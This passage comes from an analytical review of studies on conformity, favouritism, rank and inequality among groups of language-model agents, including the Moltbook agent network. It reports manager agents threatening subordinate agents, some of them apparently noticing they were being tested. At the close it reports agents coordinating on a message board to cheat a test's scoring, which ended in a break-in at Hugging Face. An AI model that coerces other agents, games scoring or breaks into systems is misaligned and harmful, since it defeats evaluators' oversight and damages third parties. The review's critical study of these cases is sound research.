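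Chen concludes that the agents conform to behaviour they have observed, that the label carries this behaviour over to strangers, and that an individual's reputation can override both. The controls are good evidence against built-in loyalty, since a loyal agent would not give its own group less because the group was generous to outsiders. They don't rule out a wish to fit in, however, because a new employee who wanted colleagues' approval would also copy what they did, including favouring another department. Copying a group's practice and seeking its acceptance lead to the same allocations, and none of the invented logs changed whether the group would see the agent's choice.

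The size of these effects also depends on wording, especially in weaker models. In GPT-4.1 mini, rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the effect of the shared past from 3.8 points to about zero. In nine stronger models, the effect remained above 2 points under all four wordings.

### Leaving, staying and being invited

Chen then tested whether agents would give up points for social reasons. In one continuation of the game, two members of the agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the others went along. When the agents could then join a neutral third group, 92 to 100 per cent of them on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models gave up three of their ten points to leave. On 13 models, no agent did so if it had not been mistreated. But the mistreated agents had also lost points, so they may have left to save points rather than for social reasons.

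A public reprimand from the rest of the group repaired more of the damage than anything the offenders did themselves. GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism toward the group, measured 15 rounds after the mistreatment ended, was 2.3 points when nobody did anything, 6.1 after the offenders apologised, 6.9 after they returned the points and 9.3 after the rest of the group reprimanded them. The agent can infer what the group as a whole approves of from a reprimand, but an apology is evidence only about the two offenders. Chen had predicted this result if the agents were following the group's norms, but a reprimand would also reassure an agent that wanted the group's acceptance.

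Giving up points to disown a cheat is closer to a sacrifice for standing. When a member of the agent's group was caught cheating, nearly all agents on 14 OpenAI models gave up a point to disavow that member in public, for no points in return. Far fewer GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o3 agents did so if the rest of the group excused the cheat. Among the Claude models, Haiku 4.5 always gave up the point, Sonnet 5.5 did so 12 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 never did. But people distancing themselves from a disgraced colleague is also very common in human writing, so the agents could just as well be repeating a familiar script.

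In a separate game with rich, middling and poor groups, Chen made 2,304 free offers to change group. Agents on eight of the 15 models accepted none, and those on six others accepted at most 10 per cent. Agents in the poor group hardly ever moved to a richer one. When the richest other group invited agents to join, all GPT-4o mini agents and 93 per cent of GPT-4o agents accepted, but at most 3 per cent did on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Terra and several other models.

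The models that moved may have done so because the new group wanted them, but an invitation is also a suggestion in the prompt, and weaker models are often more suggestible. The agents' behavior after a move counts against deep attachment to a group. Chen had every agent continue as if it had changed groups, whatever it had chosen. GPT-5.6 Terra agents mostly still said they preferred their old group, yet they gave strangers from the new group almost ten points more than strangers from the old one.

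### The speaker in the green shirt

A label can also gain influence during an experiment. In their fruit vote, Bito and colleagues included in the prompt an invented history of two earlier meetings. In both, a participant called agent_57 spoke first, several others agreed, and the group adopted the proposal. When agent_57 then recommended a fruit, four of the six models followed the recommendation more often than they followed one from someone absent from the history. This fits the evidence view, since a person whose proposals usually win may well have good judgment.

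The next test checked whether that influence would transfer to a new speaker. The prompt mentioned that agent_57 wore a green shirt, and then agent_38, wearing either a green or a yellow shirt, recommended a fruit. Three models followed agent_38 more often when it wore green, one followed it more often when it wore yellow, and two never followed it. Bito and colleagues connect the result to status construction theory, in which an irrelevant trait becomes a mark of status after people see those who have it get their way.

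The evidence for this is weak. If the shirt had no effect, and each of the four models that responded was equally likely to lean either way, at least three of them would favour green 31 per cent of the time. The prompt also states that the model had noticed what people were wearing, which strongly hints that clothing matters. The result is still compatible with Chen's finding that models use labels to extend a known pattern to strangers.

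### An experiment to separate a script from a motive

A better test would make acceptance depend on something other than agreeing with the group. Suppose an agent in Group Blue reads the record of ten earlier rounds. In each round most members gave the same answer, but the group kept the few who disagreed and dropped some who had agreed. Members and former members earn the same points, and the prompt doesn't tell the agent that it wants to stay. The other members then all give the *right* answer to a question that the agent can easily solve alone.

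An agent that weighs evidence should give the right answer, because its own judgment agrees with its group's. An agent that copies its group, as Chen's agents seem to, should also give the right answer. Only an agent that seeks Blue's acceptance has a reason to answer wrongly, and it should do so only when Blue will see its answer.

A model might still dissent because it was playing a character who is eager to be accepted. To check this, experimenters could repeat the test with different assigned personalities, an invented task, and Group Green instead of Blue as the agent's group. The agent should keep dissenting in every version only if it has a lasting disposition to seek acceptance.

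## Do ranks form among agents, and does any agent seek rank?

Researchers use "hierarchy" for three things in groups of language-model agents. An agent may defer because its prompt gives it a junior role. Influence may become unequal among agents that started out equal. Or an agent may give something up to pursue a high position.

Of deference to authority, popularity that attracts more popularity, and the pursuit of rank, only the last would be a social motive, and the first two can occur without it. A new employee can follow a manager's instructions without wanting the manager's job. A restaurant with a queue outside attracts more customers, whether or not its owner is ambitious.

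### Senior experts and junior trainees

Barkett's master's thesis at Columbia University tested whether agents defer to an assigned role. Pairs of agents rated film reviews in 2,989 trials over six conditions. One condition paired two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The prompt called one copy the "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee". The senior copy moved its rating toward its partner's in 24 per cent of trials, and the junior copy did so in 59 per cent.

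In other conditions, both agents had equal standing, or GPT-4.1 nano worked with the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Pair | Labels | First agent's deference rate (%) | Second agent's deference rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | senior and junior | 24.1 | 59.2 |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano | equal | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | senior and junior | 37.1 | 77.6 |
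| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | junior and senior | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | equal | 75.7 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo | none | 75.8 | 75.4 |

Barkett concludes that status matters between equally capable agents, but that a difference in capability matters more. The evidence in the thesis is that GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred to a stronger partner in 78 per cent of trials when their labels were equal, while a copy of GPT-4.1 nano deferred to another copy in 44 per cent.

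However, an agent can defer only when the two first ratings differ, and Barkett does not report how often they did. Two copies of one model probably give a review the same rating more often than two different models do. If identical copies disagreed in 55 per cent of trials and different models in 95 per cent, and every agent moved toward its partner in 80 per cent of disagreements, the deference rates would be 44 and 76 per cent. Those are almost exactly the rates Barkett measured with equal labels, so capability may not explain any of the difference between the two kinds of pair.

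Two other facts count against the capability explanation. If GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred because its partner was better, GPT-4.1 nano should have deferred much less, but both models deferred about equally often. The prompts also did not name the partner's model, and a model could infer little about its partner from a single number between 0 and 1.

The effect of the senior label holds up under this check. Both agents in a pair face the same disagreements, so how often they disagreed cannot explain the gap between 24 and 59 per cent. The rates also limit how often each agent could have deferred when they disagreed. The junior copy deferred in 59.2 per cent of trials, so the first ratings must have differed in at least that many, and the senior copy deferred in at most 41 per cent of disagreements (24.1 divided by 59.2). With equal labels, the same model deferred in at least 42.5 per cent of disagreements,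 because there cannot be more disagreements than trials. For GPT-4.1 nano in the mixed pairs, the limits are much further apart, at most 48 per cent as the senior partner and at least 76 per cent as an equal.

It is less clear that the junior label made an agent yield more. The junior copy yielded 15 percentage points more often than a copy with equal standing. But Barkett put the role descriptions in the prompt before the first rating, so the senior and junior copies read different instructions and may have disagreed more often. GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred in 74 to 78 per cent of trials whatever its label.

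The wording of the labels matters more than the status they describe. In a pilot, Barkett described only the partners' credentials and expertise, much as studies of people do. The gap was 6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The larger gap appeared only after Barkett named a leader and stated whose judgment "takes precedence". Barkett concludes that the models respond to instructions about roles and hardly at all to social signals. In expectation states theory, by contrast, people infer competence from a trait such as military rank without being told to defer.

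The final prompt also told every agent that considering its partner's judgment was "both legitimate and valuable", which probably raised deference in all six conditions. The design gave models no opportunity to compete for standing, although whether they do so was the thesis's question, because each trial used new copies, lasted one exchange and kept the same roles throughout.

### Bosses, subordinates and unsafe requests

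Longer conversations show a similar but smaller effect. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave agents 14 pairs of roles, such as school principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. They never instructed the lower-ranking agent to defer. Human judges saw a difference in status in 96.5 per cent of the pairs of character descriptions.

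In one test, an agent tried to persuade its partner on an everyday topic such as health or finance. In another, it made a request that a well-behaved model should refuse, with examples as mild as asking for a dirty joke. A separate model, GPT-5, judged whether the partner had given in. The table shows how often it did, for five of the six models tested:

| Model | Persuaded by a subordinate (%) | Persuaded by a superior (%) | Unsafe request from a subordinate met (%) | Unsafe request from a superior met (%) |
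|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 26.6 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0 | 30.9 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9 | 18.5 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5 | 23.2 | 6.1 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 5.2 | 7.4 |

*AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026), a Science News article, presents the result as a warning that social hierarchy can make agents more likely to follow harmful requests. That is accurate, but the agents refused about nine in ten such requests even from a superior, and rank raised compliance by only 2 to 4 percentage points. The judge also agreed with human annotators only about 80 per cent of the time, so differences this small are uncertain.

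It can be reasonable for an agent to be persuaded by a superior, because a chief financial officer probably does know more about finance than an accountant. But rank does not make an unsafe request safer, so the second test gives better evidence that rank itself has an effect. Vijjini attributes the effect to the text that AI systems learn from. "They also learn the social dynamics that come with those words," the researcher said in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*.

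The team's comparison of training stages fits this explanation. In two open models, the gaps between superiors and subordinates hardly changed after training on raters' preferences, so approval-seeking learned at that stage is an unlikely cause. Larger models were usually less affected by rank. In the Llama family, the persuasion gap fell from 6.1 points with 8 billion parameters to 1.6 with 70 billion.

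Vijjini and colleagues then added a description of the authority effect to the prompt and asked the models not to show it. The persuasion gap in GPT-5 nearly disappeared, but the instruction did much more than make the model ignore rank. It made GPT-5 almost impossible to persuade, with superiors succeeding 1.8 per cent of the time and subordinates 1.6 per cent. In the two small models in the table above, persuasion and compliance fell much less.

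A high rank also changes how an agent treats those below it. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes agents whose subordinates failed to comply. Every model tested except Anthropic's went as far as threatening the subordinate. Those models were much more coercive when the prompt described the two agents as manager and subordinate than when it described them as peers. The manager framing also made the models more likely to recognise that they were in a test, so some of the threats may have been role-play.

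### Unequal influence among identical agents

In all of these experiments, the researchers assigned the ranks. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, studied groups of 8 to 512 agents, all with the same model, prompt and tools. The agents worked on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks. They could split a task into parts, revise or contradict an earlier statement, or merge several statements into one. The researchers recorded more than 1.5 million interactions and counted each agent's contributions.

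Agents contributed unequally, and more so in larger groups. In the largest groups, the most active tenth of the agents did up to about a third of the work, 24 percentage points more than an equal share.

Some inequality would arise by chance alone. If 50 agents make 100 contributions and each contribution comes from a random agent, the five busiest will usually make a little under a quarter of them. A comparison with a perfectly equal split therefore overstates the effect. Better evidence comes from how agents chose what to work on. Venkatesh and Cui found that statements which had already attracted responses were more likely to attract further ones, and described this with the formula

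$$P(i) = \frac{x_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j x_j^{\beta}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of responses that statement $i$ has received so far, and $\beta$ sets how much past attention matters. At $\beta = 0$ all statements are equally likely to get the next response, and at $\beta = 1$ a statement with ten responses is ten times as likely to get it as a statement with one. Agents whose statements attracted attention early stayed central. Contributions were more unequal in tasks and networks with a higher $\beta$, with a correlation of 0.97.

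Part of the inequality came from how the groups were designed. Some had a star layout, with one agent at the centre, or a hierarchical layout, and others routed work according to the agents' reputations. However, past attention also mattered strongly when every agent could reach every other, so that none had a better position. The tasks may also have contributed, since the researchers built them as trees of connected subtasks, and a statement that many later steps depend on will attract many responses, whoever wrote it.

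The busiest agents, which Venkatesh and Cui call "intellectual elites", ran on the same model as the others, so they were no cleverer. Concentrating the work did not reliably help. Groups succeeded less often beyond a moderate amount of coordination, and 68 per cent of the most intensive runs failed, usually with many contradictions and few merges.

### How an early lead becomes a ranking

A calculation shows how much inequality can arise even when no agent seeks rank. Two identical agents, A and B, start with one mention each. Each new mention goes to one of them with probability proportional to the mentions it already has, which is the formula above with $\beta = 1$ and agents in place of statements. The first new mention is equally likely to go to either. If A gets it, A has two mentions to B's one and receives the next with probability 2/3.

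After 98 new mentions there are 100 in total. Suppose A received $a$ of the new ones and B received $b$, so that $a + b = 98$. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps gives the same result for every order in which this could have happened:

$$\frac{(1 \cdot 2 \cdots a)\,(1 \cdot 2 \cdots b)}{2 \cdot 3 \cdots 99} = \frac{a!\,b!}{99!}$$

There are $98!/(a!\,b!)$ such orders. Multiplying the two expressions gives $98!/99! = 1/99$, whatever $a$ is. All 99 possible results, from 1 mention for A to 99, are therefore equally likely. A or B ends with at least 80 mentions in 40 of the 99 cases, or about 40 per cent of runs. The table compares this with a process in which a fair coin decides each new mention:

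| Leader's share of the 100 mentions | Runs, mentions in proportion to the count (%) | Runs, fair coin (%) |
|---|---|---|
| at least 60% | 81 | about 5.5 |
| at least 70% | 61 | less than 0.01 |
| at least 80% | 40 | practically 0 |
| at least 90% | 20 | practically 0 |

The agent that gets the first new mention finishes ahead in about 75 per cent of runs. The ranking also becomes stable, since once there are 100 mentions, a single new one changes an agent's share by less than one percentage point. An observer who arrived at this stage would see a leader and a follower with long, consistent records, and might look for a difference between the agents that doesn't exist.

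Language-model agents could easily behave in this way. A name that appears more often in the conversation also appears more often in each agent's prompt, and in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, models were more likely to choose an option when more of the group already held it. The same process could occur on Moltbook, a social network whose members are agents. Researchers can check for it by running the group many times. If a different agent leads in each run, the lead probably came from chance, but if the same agent usually leads, something about that agent or its position in the group gives it an advantage.

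### Authority in a simulated village

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, looked for authority in longer simulations. They tested whether agents would reproduce a pattern that the sociologist Fei Xiaotong described in rural China, where obligation and trust weaken with distance from one's own family. The simulated society ran for 30 rounds with 18 agents, six in each of two clans and six without a family. In each round the agents formed communities, made speeches and proposed how to divide the work. Each agent then chose its own work, and the community shared out what it had produced. No agent held an office or could enforce a decision.

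The researchers measured an agent's authority by how often others adopted its proposals. Some agents gained much more authority than others. The number of proposals an agent made was the main predictor, with a regression coefficient of 0.82 when all the agents had similar skills and 0.78 when the groups had different ones. How much an agent talked and the benefits it had accumulated made no reliable difference.

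This result follows almost entirely from arithmetic. If the others adopt 30 per cent of all proposals whoever makes them, an agent that makes 20 will have six adopted and one that makes ten will have three. The first agent has twice the authority on this measure, although the others respect it no more. Ji and colleagues reasonably describe the pattern as control of the agenda. But an agent could make many proposals because it wants influence or only because it tends to write a lot, and agents in this simulation give up nothing by making proposals.

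The design also supplied much of the social structure. The clans existed from the start, and agents formed communities with those they felt closest to, so they mostly heard proposals from their own relatives. When skills were similar, only 6.9 per cent of proposals went from one clan to the other, although such pairs make up 24 per cent of all possible pairs (36 of 153). The prompts made each agent assess the others' behaviour on five scales, including the conferral of status and the assertion of power. Agents that must think about status and power in every round are likely to act as if these matter.

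Ji and colleagues separate the conditions they built in from the patterns they count as results, and they say that the patterns depend on how they designed the agents' reasoning.

### Agents that never read human text

Language models are trained on many stories about bosses, kings and school cliques, so a ranking among them could come from a social script. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* by training small neural networks from scratch, without any text. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually repeats those that earn more points.

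The agents played Chicken, a game in which each of two players chooses "hawk" or "dove". The table shows the points for the first player and then the second:

| | Second plays dove | Second plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| First plays dove | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| First plays hawk | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

A player does best by playing hawk against a dove and dove against a hawk, so a pair tends to settle into a pattern in which one player always takes the 5 points and the other loses 2. The program randomly paired the six agents in each population every round, and an agent knew only which opponent it faced. The researchers counted one agent as dominant over another if its rate of playing hawk in their encounters was at least 55 percentage points higher.

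The populations formed clear hierarchies. Six agents make 15 pairs, and each pair can settle in two ways, so there are 32,768 possible results. Only 720 of these are straight rankings from first to sixth, and the rest contain at least one cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If every pair had settled independently by chance, about 2 per cent of the populations would have formed a straight ranking. Across 300 populations, the researchers found 248 different hierarchies, of which 231 were straight rankings. What an agent learned against one opponent therefore affected how it treated the others, probably because it used a single network for all of them.

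The agents began without assigned ranks, and the top-ranked agent differed between populations. The hierarchy depended on agents recognizing their opponents. Dominance relationships weakened as the researchers added more random noise to the opponent's identity.

New agents could also learn an existing hierarchy. When two experienced agents joined four untrained ones, the newcomers' ranks relative to one another matched the old population's in a median of 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The experienced agents kept playing hawk against those they expected to yield, so a newcomer that challenged them usually lost 10 points.

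These results show that a hierarchy can form without human text or a built-in wish for status. But the payoffs always favoured the dominant player, and the researchers note that they did not include the risks and sacrifices of high rank in animal societies. The agents learned to collect points, and in this game they did that by dominating. A dominant agent that meets a challenge with hawk loses 10 points, instead of the 2 it would lose by playing dove. It recovers the difference in two later encounters if the other agent yields, because it gets 7 points more each time than it would by yielding itself.

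Language models do not normally learn from such payoffs during a conversation, so the experiment provides little evidence about where their rankings come from. It does show that a developer who trained agents together for rewards that favour dominance could produce dominance unintentionally.

### How much survives when researchers add controls

Several findings about groups of agents have weakened when other researchers repeated the experiments more carefully. Chen's October 2026 study of favouritism cites *The PIMMUR Principles* for the claim that most reported collective effects in agent societies vanish or reverse once proper controls are added. The PIMMUR audit checked each study against six requirements: the agents should differ from one another, interact directly, have a memory, not be steered by the prompt and not guess what the experiment is about, and the researchers should compare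 the results with data on real people.

Of the 576 studies, 91.1 per cent failed at least one requirement and 14 met all six. The last requirement matters less here, because agents could form ranks without resembling people. Only eight studies were in the category covering self-disclosure, identity and status, so there is little research on rank.

Chen's summary goes further than the audit, because the claim that most effects vanish rests on five repeated experiments. The auditors chose those five because each broke a requirement and had published its code, so they do not show how many of the other 571 would fail. In three of the five, which simulated fake news, friendship and enmity, and the herd effect, the effects weakened but did not disappear completely.

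In the fourth experiment, 15 agents passed a message from one to the next. The original prompt had told them to be as accurate as possible. Without that instruction, the message drifted from its original meaning faster, about as fast as when the prompt asked them to be inaccurate.

The fifth experiment comes closest to studying rank, and its main result held when the experiment was repeated. New agents joined a social network one at a time and chose friends, and a few agents became far more popular than the rest. In the original version, each newcomer read a list of names and friend counts, which strongly encourages it to choose the popular ones. In the repeat, newcomers did not see the counts and talked with the others one to one before choosing. Popularity was still very unequal, and its distribution was statistically indistinguishable from the original.

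Two identical agents can end up with very different numbers of mentions because each mention makes the next one more likely. The repeated friendship experiment suggests that popularity may become unequal even when agents cannot see who is popular. The agents may have found some conversation partners friendlier, or all preferred the same kind of personality. Either way, the inequality did not require any agent to seek popularity.

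The auditors varied the wording and set-up on purpose in their repeats, but small accidental changes also matter. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) tested four models in a prisoner's dilemma and in a simulated social network, and found that minor changes in how the researchers built the simulation could alter its outcome. The two studies of inequality therefore need repeating with different designs before their exact figures mean much. Their general finding, that influence becomes unequal, has a simple explanation and is likely to hold.

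### Would an agent pay for rank?

To show that an agent seeks rank, a study would have to offer it a higher position that brings no other advantage and make it give something up to get there. None of the studies described here does this. The agents in Barkett's study and in Vijjini and colleagues' study could not change their roles. The agents in the simulated village could make as many proposals as they liked without giving anything up. In the game of Chicken, a high rank earned more points than a low one. The reasoning models that cooperated more when future opponents would see their choice gave up points for a good reputation, but opponents also treated agents with a good reputation better.

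A simple experiment could test whether agents seek rank. Each agent could receive ten points per round and have the option to spend two of them on the title "leader", which the other agents would see but which would bring no points or extra say in decisions. An agent that only maximizes its points should never buy the title. An agent that follows a script might buy it in a story about an ambitious office, but stop when the title is an invented word. An agent that seeks rank should buy whichever title the others treat as the highest, buy it less often as it requires more points, and stop buying it when no other agent can see it.

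Some of Chen's experiments come close to showing agents seeking rank. Agents could give up one of their ten points to display their group's badge. GPT-5.4 agents did so 98 per cent of the time, but only 48 per cent of the time after a member of their group was caught cheating. GPT-6 Astra agents never did so in ordinary conditions, but 79 per cent of them did after a member of their group succeeded. When humans display their ties to successful people, psychologists call it basking in reflected glory.

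That is closer to paying for standing than anything else in these studies, but a badge shows which group an agent belongs to, not its position within the group. The prompt also named the badge as an option, so buying it may have seemed like the expected choice. The behaviour was not general, since pride in the group rose after a member's success in only eight of the 15 OpenAI models.

Chen offered agents free moves between groups, which gave those in the poor group a chance to rise in status, but they hardly ever accepted. The prompt listed each agent's wealth beside its name, so all agents could see the ranking. Agents kept their own wealth when they moved, so a poor agent that joined the rich group would gain only the association.

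The poor agents had just spent ten rounds sharing points with their own group, and loyalty to partners who had treated them well may have outweighed any wish for a better position. Most of those who stayed said they did so because their group had repaid their support.

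## Agent groups that formed outside the laboratory

In most of the experiments described so far, a researcher decided whom the agents would meet and what they would discuss. In 2026, two large groups formed without such direction. Moltbook, a public social network for agents, opened in January. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents shared a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The peers in these groups were not scripted, but there was no control condition, so the causes of the agents' behavior are harder to establish than in an experiment.

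### How Moltbook keeps score

Moltbook resembles the discussion site Reddit. Agents post and comment in topic communities called submolts, and they vote posts and comments up or down. People may read but are not supposed to take part. Most of the agents work elsewhere as personal or coding assistants, typically through OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the owner's computer.

The two visible measures of an agent's standing are its karma, a running reputation score meant to reflect votes on its contributions, and its followers, the other agents subscribed to it. The homepage shows a ranking based on karma, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

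Karma seems to be a much weaker guide to who writes well-liked posts and comments on Moltbook than on human forums. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. An agent's karma was almost unrelated to how much it had posted and commented (a correlation of 0.05) or how many followers it had (0.001). The agent with the most karma, about 235,000, had written four posts. No post in the collection had more than 7,858 upvotes, so those four cannot account for the score, and the researchers infer that somebody assigned it from outside.

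Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, 2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers in a much smaller sample of 3,050 posts. They take this as a sign that agents follow peers who have earned their trust. But a widely seen post can bring its author both votes and followers, whether or not anyone trusts the author.

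### A few accounts with nearly all the votes

Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, measured inequality among 15,083 accounts in Moltbook's first 12 days. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one account has everything:

| Per account | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Posts written | 0.601 |
| Comments written | 0.926 |
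| Upvotes received | 0.992 |

The top 1 per cent of accounts, 151 in all, received 97 per cent of the upvotes, and the coefficient was still 0.786 without them. Comments were less concentrated. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) found that, in a snapshot from 2 February, five days after the launch, a tenth of the agents received nearly half of all comments and replies. Such heavy concentration is also normal among people. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found the same general pattern of popularity on Moltbook as in human online communities, except that upvotes grew more slowly than discussion.

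Agents that started posting early received far more upvotes. Price and colleagues divided the accounts into four equal groups by the date of their first post. The earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes per agent, the next two averaged 33 and 16, and the latest averaged 1.9. Cumulative advantage, where attention attracts more attention, would produce this pattern, but the researchers list other possible causes. The latest agents had only a few days to collect votes, and the first ones may have had more skilled owners, help from the platform or fewer competitors.

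The vote counts are also doubtful. In Price and colleagues' data, one post had 886,840 upvotes at a time when the researchers could find only about 15,000 accounts that had posted or commented. In the later and much larger collection, the highest total was 7,858. Either Moltbook deleted votes in between or the later collection missed the post. Operators could register agents in bulk during the first days, so many early votes may have come from accounts that never read anything.

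It is also unclear whether the early leaders kept their position. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, mapped who commented on whom each day and scored every agent by PageRank, which is higher for agents whose posts draw comments from agents that get attention themselves. The top agents' share of PageRank fell sharply after the first few days, and different agents led on different days, which suggests that early leads did not become a stable ranking. Running totals can hide such changes, because an account that drew many comments in its first week can stay near the top even if hardly anyone reads it later. The most commented-on agent overall received 4,462 of 1.84 million comments, or about one in 400.

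### Comments without conversation

Agents on Moltbook rarely answered one another. Reciprocity, the share of links that go both ways (A comments on B's posts and B comments on A's), was about 1 per cent in Price and colleagues' data and 3.3 per cent in Zerhoudi and colleagues'. For human networks, Zerhoudi and colleagues cite 22 per cent on Twitter and 30 to 60 per cent in other online communities. The exact gap is uncertain because the Twitter figure measures following, not commenting, and Price's data included at most 100 comments per post. Hou and Ji compared Moltbook with randomly shuffled versions of its own network rather than with human networks. They kept each agent's number of links the same and found that mutual ties were rarer on Moltbook than in the shuffled versions.

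In 91.4 per cent of the threads with comments, the original poster never joined in, and in 85.6 per cent no comment received a reply. Half of the first comments arrived within 55 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues also used a program to classify how comments related to the posts they answered. It classified 64.6 per cent of comments as having no argumentative connection to the post and only 0.01 per cent as disagreeing with it.

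This low level of disagreement does not necessarily indicate extreme conformity. A comment unrelated to a post does not defer to it, and the program may miss the politer ways in which an assistant disagrees because it learned from human debates.

### Do agents on Moltbook change to fit in?

In sociology, socialisation means taking on the norms of a group by living in it. Li, Li and Zhou looked for it among agents in 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments up to 8 February. They converted each post into a list of numbers, with similar lists for posts similar in meaning, and tested whether agents changed in response to others.

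In one test, the researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent and identified the three with the best votes and the three with the worst. If agents learned from approval, their next ten posts should have moved toward the successful ones. On average they did not move, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Another test compared an agent's 20 posts before it commented on something with its 20 posts afterwards. The later posts were no closer to what it had commented on. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, and only one received recommendations of accounts or posts that existed.

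An agent that wanted approval should have repeated what earned it, so the first test counts against a social motive, but only if the agents saw the votes on their posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook's agents as having no lasting memory between visits, and until March the platform's instructions did not include checking the responses to their own posts. Li and colleagues, by contrast, list agent memory as one of the platform's features. If many agents never looked, the result is weak evidence of how they would have responded to the votes.

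The second test seems to contradict the laboratory studies, where models readily moved toward what others had said. But in those studies, the others' opinions were still in the model's prompt when it answered. On Moltbook, an agent may write its next post hours after its comment, when the other agent's text is no longer in its prompt, so any influence that depends on the prompt would be gone too.

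### Owners, checklists and the order of the feed

People could have produced much of the apparent social behaviour of agents on Moltbook. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, and that an unsecured database let people post as any agent. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in Li's data.

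Li used the timing of agents' posts to identify which agents ran on their own. An OpenClaw agent wakes on a schedule, so its posts should come at regular intervals unless its owner also prompts it by hand. Li measured irregularity as the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. An agent whose intervals average four hours, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3 per cent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

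The second figure is probably too high. On 5 February, in the middle of Li's two weeks, Moltbook changed the recommended interval from four hours to 30 minutes. An agent that posted 20 times at the old interval and 40 times at the new one would score 0.99 without any human involvement. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents had irregular timing, but they acted in bursts, often with less than a second between actions, which suggests scripts rather than people.

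In the most famous episodes, agents appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism, announce that they were conscious and publish manifestos against humanity. Li traced six such phenomena to the accounts that started them and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four came from accounts with signs of human involvement, one followed suggestions from the platform, and one was mixed.

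Autonomous agents had instructions too. Once its owner has installed Moltbook, an OpenClaw agent regularly downloads a checklist from the platform and works through it: read the feed, perhaps comment, perhaps post. The instructions said that communities need participation to thrive and urged agents to "be the friend who shows up." Because the Internet Archive had saved old copies of these files, Zerhoudi and colleagues could compare behaviour before and after each change:

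| Date | New instruction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Limits on what a new agent may do on its first day | 32.9 actions per new agent | 4.0 |
| About 1 March | Do not post just because time has passed | 33,868 posts a day | 17,616 |
| About 1 March | Upvote everything you enjoy | 4.4% of comments have an upvote | 4.8% |
| About 1 March | Reply first to activity on your own posts | Authors join 13.1% of their threads | 12.7% |

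The researchers conclude that agents follow the checklist's explicit steps and ignore general advice. The last row does not fit this conclusion, since replying was the new checklist's top priority and that row shows no change. The researchers had only four days of data after the checklist changed, and no group of agents that kept the old instructions, so other events could have affected every row. But changes as large and sudden as those in the first two rows are hard to attribute to the agents' interactions with one another.

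The order of the feed could explain much of the inequality, since agents may have responded to whatever posts were at the top. Moltbook ranks posts by score, so a post with a few early votes appears higher, and more agents see it when they next check the site. An agent's karma was the best predictor of whether its posts got any response, while the length of a post had almost no relation to its votes.

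Of the three views, the script view explains the most about Moltbook. The agents wrote posts, greetings and profiles in the style of a forum, and some habits, including a flattering tone and nearly identical descriptions of themselves, survived every change of instructions. Agents would have to attend to one another's judgments to treat the majority as evidence, and they mostly did not. If they had wanted status enough to override their checklist, they should have gone back to see how their posts had done, but more than nine times in ten they didn't. A weaker desire for status could have gone unnoticed, because the routine gave agents little opportunity to act on it.

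### A message board that nobody planned

In the July case, by contrast, the agents replied to one another constantly. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the case for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which many tasks were impossible as set. They used the board to look for ways to cheat the scoring, and this grew into a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

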